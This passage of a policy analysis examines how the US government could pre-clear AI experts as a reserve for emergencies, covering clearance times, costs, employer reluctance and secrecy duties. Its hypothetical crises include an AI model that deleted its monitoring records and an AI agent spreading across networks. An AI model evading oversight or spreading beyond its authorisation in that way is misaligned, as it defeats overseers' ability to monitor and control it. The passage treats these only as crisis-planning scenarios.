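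The volunteers also took up local staff's time, because staff had to translate for them and help them use computer systems in Hebrew. This worked best when a hospital paired each volunteer with a junior doctor. Mendlovic and colleagues, some of whom are health ministry officials, do not report how many days passed between a hospital's request and a doctor's first shift. They also warn that the model may not suit countries without a large or committed diaspora.

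| Register | Registered | Deployed or assigned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, early April 2020 | 89,456 | 7,000 | 8% |
| New York, end of April 2020 | 96,000 | More than 12,000 | 13% |
| California, autumn 2020 | About 95,000 | 530 | 0.6% |
| Brazil, to February 2022 | 1,007,566 | 157,755 | 16% |
| Israel, to August 2025 | 7,032 | 453 | 6% |

The shares can't be used to rank the registers, because the registers counted different things and some places needed more help than others. All four registers also added most or all of their names after the emergency had begun, so they show more about mass recruitment in a crisis than about vetting in advance.

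### Volunteers who registered beforehand

The Medical Reserve Corps, a network of local volunteer units that can use ESAR-VHP to check their members, is a better test. It had more than 100,000 health volunteers in September 2019. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) draws on interviews with six state-level coordinators, 22 unit leaders and 31 volunteers across six states and Puerto Rico. The unit leaders called volunteers essential, and those in four of the seven places said some work, such as mass vaccination clinics, would have been impossible without them. But unit leaders helped choose the volunteers GAO interviewed, and GAO warns that its findings may not apply elsewhere.

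Many volunteers in the pandemic had not registered in advance. One unit in Illinois grew from 200 members to about 2,000, so at least 90 percent of its members at the peak were newcomers. It later shrank to about 220. The newcomers had to go through the state registries, and some leaders found the ESAR-VHP application cumbersome. Checking licences was a particular burden in states whose registries could not do it automatically. The 200 original members may have helped most by giving newcomers an organisation to join. Leaders in Colorado said their units could switch quickly from the pandemic to wildfires because volunteers already knew how the response worked.

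The lists were unreliable. GAO found that 281 of 678 units, or 41 percent, reported the same number of volunteers every year from 2020 to 2023, although unit leaders described large rises and falls in volunteer numbers during that period. Federal officials could not tell whether those units had failed to update their figures. GAO does not report how many registered volunteers responded when a unit called them, which is probably the number planners need most.

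Surveys are a poor guide to how many people will volunteer, because people overestimate what they will do. *Health professional student's volunteering activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of published research, found that between 19.5 and 91.5 percent of students were willing to volunteer, depending on the study, and between 6.5 and 67.9 percent did. The two ranges come partly from different studies, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how much students overestimated.

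### What carries over to AI experts

A medical licence shows that a doctor has completed years of training and examinations. The issuing board publishes it, so anyone can look it up in minutes and get the same answer. AI safety has no board that examines researchers or strikes them off for bad work. An agency could read a university researcher's papers and phone two of her colleagues in about a day, but a company engineer's best work may be secret.

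Whether someone can keep secrets is harder still to establish, because adjudicators can differ in their judgement of a person. Hospitals mainly need to keep out impostors and incompetent doctors, but a foreign intelligence service would probably send a real AI expert, who would pass any test of skill. Supervision also protects patients better than it protects secrets, because a senior surgeon can take over when a volunteer makes a mistake, but a supervisor cannot take back information that a spy has already read.

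| Feature of the health registries | Would it work for AI experts? |
|---|---|
| Automatic licence checks | No, because there is no licence to check |
| Four credential levels | Only if officials agreed on new evidence of skill |
| Recognition of another state's licence | Partly, since agencies already have rules for accepting each other's clearances |
| Supervised work before checks finish | Yes for unclassified work, but with more risk for secrets |
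| A permit for one institution and a fixed period | Yes, and one-time access to classified information already resembles it |
| Liability, injury cover and employers' consent agreed beforehand | Yes, with little change |
| Open public sign-up | Poorly |

A public appeal would be tempting in an emergency because it produces large numbers of volunteers within days. California could discard two-thirds of its volunteers by checking their names against a list of licences, but if 10,000 people answered an appeal for AI experts, somebody would have to read every application. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours, or five weeks for a team of 25 people working 40 hours a week. The team would need to know enough about AI to recognise an expert, and its members would not be working on the emergency while they read applications.

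## Could reservists be given access before a crisis begins?

A federal agency could clear AI experts before a crisis. Investigating 400 of them would cost about $2.4 million. The agency could not grant all of their access in advance, because nobody knows which files a future emergency will involve, but it could settle almost everything else. A reservist would then need only a briefing and a working account when the agency called her up. President Trump ordered a reserve of roughly this kind in June 2026. By early December, the main public sign of it was a draft recruitment site that officials had put online by mistake.

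### The main proposals

The fullest proposal, made by the Institute for Law & AI in November 2025, is for a National AI Reserve Corps. The corps would clear experts from companies, universities and non-profits in advance and train them together regularly. They would keep their ordinary jobs until a crisis, then join the government for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute did not settle who should run the corps, but it compared the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

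The Institute for Law & AI prefers a reserve corps to a larger permanent staff partly because of cost. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. At that rate, 200 permanent specialists would cost more than $100 million a year, and ordinary federal pay caps would not allow such salaries. The Institute for Law & AI also argues that the people with the most current knowledge are usually those still working at the leading edge, mostly outside government. It thinks the corps is the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough by itself.

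It also recommends "zero-hour" contracts, under which the government pays a retainer to keep experts ready for immediate call-up. An agency would negotiate the terms before a crisis, ideally with several suppliers, so that it only had to place an order when one began. Such orders normally take weeks, so the retainer would have to require a faster response. Unlike volunteers on a list, the supplier would have a duty to send someone. The agency would probably have to specify the number of cleared people in the contract, because the industrial security rule forbids contractors to build up a reserve of cleared staff.

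Some agencies can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. The government used them during the pandemic to develop vaccines and treatments. But they are meant for research and prototypes, so an agency probably could not use one just to borrow people. The institute notes that the Commerce Department can't sign them.

The America First Policy Institute proposed a part-time Tech Force Reserve in March 2026. The existing Tech Force is an OPM programme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years. Reservists would work up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. Congress would give the War Department $100 million for pay and clearances, though the department could start a smaller trial under existing law. At the top ordinary federal salary of $195,200, or about $750 a working day, $100 million would cover roughly 970 people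 for the full 130 days. Clearances would make up less than 6 percent of the cost.

These reservists would also help the department use AI in ordinary times, so their need for access would be easier to justify than that of people who only wait for an emergency. But some would have used many of their 130 days before an emergency came.

*America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, published in mid-2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a "Cleared AI Talent Reserve" with clearances processed in advance. The group wants Congress to create the reserve in the annual defence bill, so that it has its own funding and a later president can't simply drop it.

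### The reserve that the president ordered

Section 5(b) of the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave OPM's director 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) as "top non-governmental experts", would support federal work on AI and national security "as needed".

OPM has to coordinate with Homeland Security and consult several other officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, who sets the clearance rules. But the section does not mention clearances or set a size, a budget or any rules for calling people up, and the work depends on funding from Congress. The deadline to "initiate efforts" was easy to meet, since holding a meeting would be enough. The memorandum's classified annex, promised within 90 days, could contain some of the missing details.

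On 1 December 2026, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website for the reserve. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises a report by The Washington Sun, which obtained screenshots. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the War Department in emergencies, explaining where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. An OPM spokesperson said staff had published the draft by mistake, but that it reflected the president's order.

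According to Wolfram, applicants must be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold a clearance, OPM has avoided the vetting delay by excluding anyone who would need vetting. In that case, the university researcher could not have joined before the theft, and probably few academics could. If OPM will instead sponsor people for clearances after selecting them, the reserve would be much more useful. Either reading is possible, because Wolfram's account is second-hand and the draft may change.

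OPM should be able to find enough candidates. The Tech Force offered long-term jobs and received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute, and a reserve would take much less of people's time. But Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reported in mid-November that only about 500 engineers, roughly half of a planned cohort, had started work eleven months after OPM announced the programme. At that pace, a reserve that OPM started to fill in January 2027 might not be ready before 2028.

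Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that the reserve lacks the funding and legal basis to survive a change of administration. The next president takes office in January 2029. If the researcher joined in the summer of 2027 and the new administration closed the reserve soon after taking office, she would have served for about 18 months, and her clearance could be restarted only within the following 24 months.

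### What a complete arrangement would include

In a crisis, the researcher might need access to both a government agency and an AI company, and neither can grant access to the other. A complete arrangement would prepare her access to both in advance.

A government agency would appoint her as an occasional consultant and write her post into its emergency plan, perhaps as one of ten analysts of stolen models. Having a planned post would help the agency justify her clearance under the rule that keeps the number of eligible people to a minimum. If she began the paperwork on 4 January 2027, she could expect a Top Secret decision around 30 May at the recent average pace. The agency would then enrol her in continuous vetting and ask her once a year about new foreign contacts, which the vetting software would probably miss. Other agencies that might need her could agree beforehand to accept her clearance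 and decide on her suitability at the same time.

There seems to be no public example of a standing agreement that would give an outside reservist access to a leading AI company in any future emergency. METR's work with Anthropic and OpenAI comes closest. Under a standing agreement, the reservist would pass the company's background check and sign a non-disclosure agreement before an emergency began. The agreement would list the tasks the reservist might do and the access each one requires. For instance, a reservist investigating why a model had deleted its monitoring records might get transcripts and supervised use of the model, but no copy of the weights.

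| Part of the arrangement | Government | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The agency whose emergency plan includes her post | The company's head of security |
| Vetting | Top Secret investigation and a suitability decision | Background check against a written standard |
| Upkeep | Continuous vetting and yearly questions about foreign contacts | A new check every year or two |
| Secrecy terms | Standard Form 312 before her first classified drill | A standing non-disclosure agreement with publication terms |
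| Technical preparation | A reserved desk and an account that staff can switch on | A locked account on a test system |
| Call-up | A named official, with a written task and an end date | A named executive, with a deputy for nights and weekends |

The June memorandum could help companies prepare to admit reservists. It lets agencies offer willing companies vetting help, as well as joint exercises in which teams attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The memorandum does not mention admitting reservists to companies, but these exercises would be a natural place to test whether a company could do it.

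The agency could use two kinds of cheap drill to test reservists' availability and access. In the first, it would phone every reservist without warning and ask whether they could report for work within 48 hours. Planners otherwise have to guess how many could. In the second, a few reservists would complete every step from answering the call to opening a file, which should expose expired badges and missing accounts.

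If officials can call up reservists whenever they are short of staff, employers will soon stop releasing them. If the definition of an emergency is too strict, lawyers may spend the first week of a crisis arguing about whether it qualifies. One solution is to let a senior official call up a small team for two weeks and require the agency head's approval for a longer or larger call-up.

### What 400 reservists would cost

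Suppose the government wants 200 experts in a crisis and expects half of its reservists to respond. It therefore enrols 400, and it replaces the fifth who leave each year. DCSA charges $5,890 for a Top Secret-level investigation, and continuous vetting costs $83.40 a year. The response rate, the turnover and the table's figures for drills and staff are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | First year | Each later year |
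|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 400 people, then 80 replacements a year | $2.36 million | $0.47 million |
| Continuous vetting | 400 people | $0.03 million | $0.03 million |
| Drills | Five paid days each at $750 a day | $1.50 million | $1.50 million |
| Staff | Ten organisers at $200,000 each, with overheads | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
| Total | | $5.89 million | $4.00 million |

After the first year, the investigations account for only about an eighth of the cost. Most of the money goes to the drills and the people who keep the list current. An agency would probably cut these first, since the list would look the same without them.

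If the agency enrolled 400 reservists, 200 would respond on average. Even if they decided independently, there would be an almost 50 percent chance of getting fewer than 200, and the agency would need to enroll about 435 to be 95 percent sure of getting at least 200. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because the same crisis would keep many of them at their own companies.

### What the reserve would gain in a 90-day crisis

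The next table compares three ways to find 200 people, using the earlier averages of 146 days for a full Top Secret clearance and 24 days for quick checks. It assumes that rooms and computers are ready, that the last steps take three days, that officials need a week to find newcomers, and that reservists need two days to get away from their jobs. It also assumes that a quarter of the newcomers fail to get an interim clearance, mostly because of foreign ties.

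| Starting point | Wait before classified work | Days left in the crisis | People who can start | Days of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who wait for a full clearance | 156 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomers with interim clearances | 34 days | 56 | 150 | 8,400 |
| Cleared reservists | 5 days | 85 | 200 | 17,000 |

On these assumptions, the reserve doubles the classified work that experts can do. It matters most at the start, because by day 30 the reservists have done 5,000 days of work and the newcomers none. In a year-long crisis, the newcomers would do more than four-fifths as much work as the reservists, since most of those refused interim clearance would get full clearance after five months.

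Whether the reserve is worth the money depends on how often crises happen. Over ten years, it would cost about $42 million, not counting pay during a crisis. If the government used it once in that time, each of the 8,600 extra days of expert work would cost nearly $4,900. That is a lot to pay for advice, but little compared with the cost of even a modest disaster that the advice might prevent. An agency that used interim clearances well would get the other 8,400 days without a reserve, so the case for one is weaker than a comparison with full clearances suggests.

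### Choosing the wrong people

A list drawn up in 2027 might contain the wrong specialists by 2030. The Institute for Law & AI outlines seven different crises, including misuse of a model for biological weapons and an AI agent that spreads across networks, and says it is very uncertain which kind will occur. It also sorts the experts into eight groups by skill. If the 400 reservists were divided evenly among these groups, each would have 50 members, and about 25 would respond. In an emergency that needed 60 data forensics specialists, the agency would be about 35 short.

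Turnover can keep the reserve's skills current. If the agency replaces a fifth of its reservists each year, about half the list will be new after three years, and it can choose replacements with the skills it lacks. In a crisis, it will still have to bring in some people from outside the reserve on interim clearances. Reservists could make that easier by suggesting whom to call and by supervising newcomers who are allowed to see only one file. Without a reserve, officials would have to choose everyone in the first week, when they are least likely to choose well.

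### Employers who refuse

The institute acknowledges that companies may not release their staff when they need them most. Suppose 240 of the 400 reservists work for AI companies and a fault affects the whole industry. If the companies release one in five of them, and half of the other 160 reservists respond, the agency gets 128 people. To get 200 at that rate, it would have had to enrol 625 reservists.

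Congress could protect reservists' jobs, as it did in 2022 when it extended military reservists' job protections to the on-call civilian staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). But this would only guarantee that an expert could return to her job. She may still decide that her colleagues need her more than the government does, and she could be right; if she stays to repair her company's model, for example, she is also responding to the crisis.

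The agency could plan for this by recruiting more people from universities and non-profit organisations, and by limiting how many it takes from any one company. It could also ask employers to sign an agreement in advance to release staff for a fixed period, such as 30 days. Many would probably sign more readily if they knew the agency would not take their whole security team.

### A list that spies would want

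A foreign intelligence service would learn a lot from a list of the experts the United States plans to call in an AI emergency, especially if it showed their tasks. OPM, which is setting up the reserve, lost millions of vetting files in 2015. On the day the draft recruitment site appeared, Heckman (2026) reported in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* that OPM had closed public access to two data dashboards while it reviewed how accessible the underlying data were. OPM described this as a precaution.

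A spy would gain more from knowing which reservist has which task, and from the debts and family ties in the vetting files, than from the names alone, since leading AI researchers put their names on papers and company websites. The agency could store the tasks separately from the names, keep both on a classified network, and ask reservists not to advertise their membership. It should also tell them how to report a suspicious approach. The institute raises the physical security of AI experts as a question for further study, and a leaked list would make it more urgent.

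A spy could also join the reserve. If one applicant in 1,000 is harmful and vetting catches half of them, a reserve of 400 has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one. But early clearance only makes people eligible for access, and they see no secrets until a drill or a call-up. An agency can therefore limit the damage between crises by using invented cases in its drills instead of real intelligence.

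### Secrecy for life

The researcher's secrecy agreement has no end date. Before she receives SCI, she must sign another agreement that requires her to submit for government review anything she writes that might draw on it. The reviewers have up to 30 working days to answer, so she and her co-authors and students could miss a conference deadline while they wait. The penalties for a breach can be severe. In 1980, the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

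Some independent researchers would refuse these terms, particularly those who criticise the government or AI companies in their work. A researcher who studies how models deceive people might reasonably fear that a week of classified work would make people suspicious of her papers for the next ten years.

Clearing her in advance need not create most of these duties, because she signs the agreements to get access, and eligibility alone does not require them. But the classified exercise that helps to justify her clearance would require her to sign the first agreement. The agency could reduce the burden by holding that exercise at the Secret level, on a narrow subject far from her own research, and leaving the SCI agreement until a call-up, when she could decide whether the emergency justified the duties that come with it.

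For work inside companies, the standing agreement could guarantee a reservist's right to publish her own methods and give the company ten days to object to specific security details. Even then, if a government enrolled nearly every independent evaluator, few people would be free to criticise its response, so it would be wise to leave some out.

### Engineers from rival companies

A company that has just lost its most valuable model will not want a competitor's engineer reading its records. The draft recruitment site has a similar restriction. Officials said volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. If ethics officials treated an industry-wide fault as tied to every AI company, they would exclude all 240 company employees in the earlier example. If half of the remaining 160 responded, the agency would have 80 people.

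Company staff could still do useful work on other tasks. An engineer from a competitor could help protect a power grid from the stolen model without seeing how its owner built it. Academics and organisations such as METR are better candidates for work inside the company. A company could also name the competitors whose staff it would never admit, so planners could at least send those people elsewhere.

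Dan Meyer, a lawyer who spoke to The Washington Sun, was doubtful about relying on outside volunteers. "It has been tried, and it has been difficult," he said, according to Wolfram. Legal experts warned that strict ethics rules apply even to unpaid roles. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called temporary outside advisers a "band aid" and argued that agencies need skilled staff of their own. She is right that reservists can't replace permanent staff, because someone inside the agency has to recognise the emergency, pick the right experts and judge their advice.

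### Cheaper steps

Without a reserve, an agency's cheapest useful step would be to ask likely experts to fill in a private copy of the long questionnaire and update it every year. They can't submit it without a sponsor, but having the answers ready could save them a week or more in a crisis.

Priority processing would save more time, but DCSA would have to create a new route for contractors' staff, because it no longer accepts their requests for faster handling. A full clearance would still take too long. If a form completed in advance removed all 20 days of initiation, and priority cut adjudication from 126 days to 14, a contractor's first Top Secret clearance would take 111 days. Both steps would help more with an interim clearance. If the agency had also appointed the researcher in advance, and priority cut the quick checks to a week, she could begin classified work about 10 days after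 the call.

That is only five days later than a cleared reservist, but the agency would save only the cost of the investigations. It would still need people to keep the list current and run the drills. This approach also would not help experts who fail to get an interim clearance, whose cases most need the extra months.

Clearing a smaller group could be a better compromise. In the earlier example of a team of 20, only three people needed intelligence reports. At the same proportion, 30 of 200 experts would need clearances, and the agency could enrol 60 to be reasonably sure of getting them. Investigating 60 people would cost about $353,000. The other 340 reservists would need only company agreements and lighter checks, and they would avoid the government's lifelong secrecy duties. The cleared group could be too small, however, if the crisis involved more classified evidence than planners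 expected.

Agencies could also identify the AI experts already on their staff. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that each agency list its staff's AI skills and clearances. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that the War Department can't reliably identify its AI-capable personnel, so it may have cleared experts it does not know about. Former employees are another source. Wolfram reports that more than a thousand people have left CISA. Those who held clearances when they left in 2025 could get them back within days if a new sponsor asked, but most will reach the 24-month limit during 2027.
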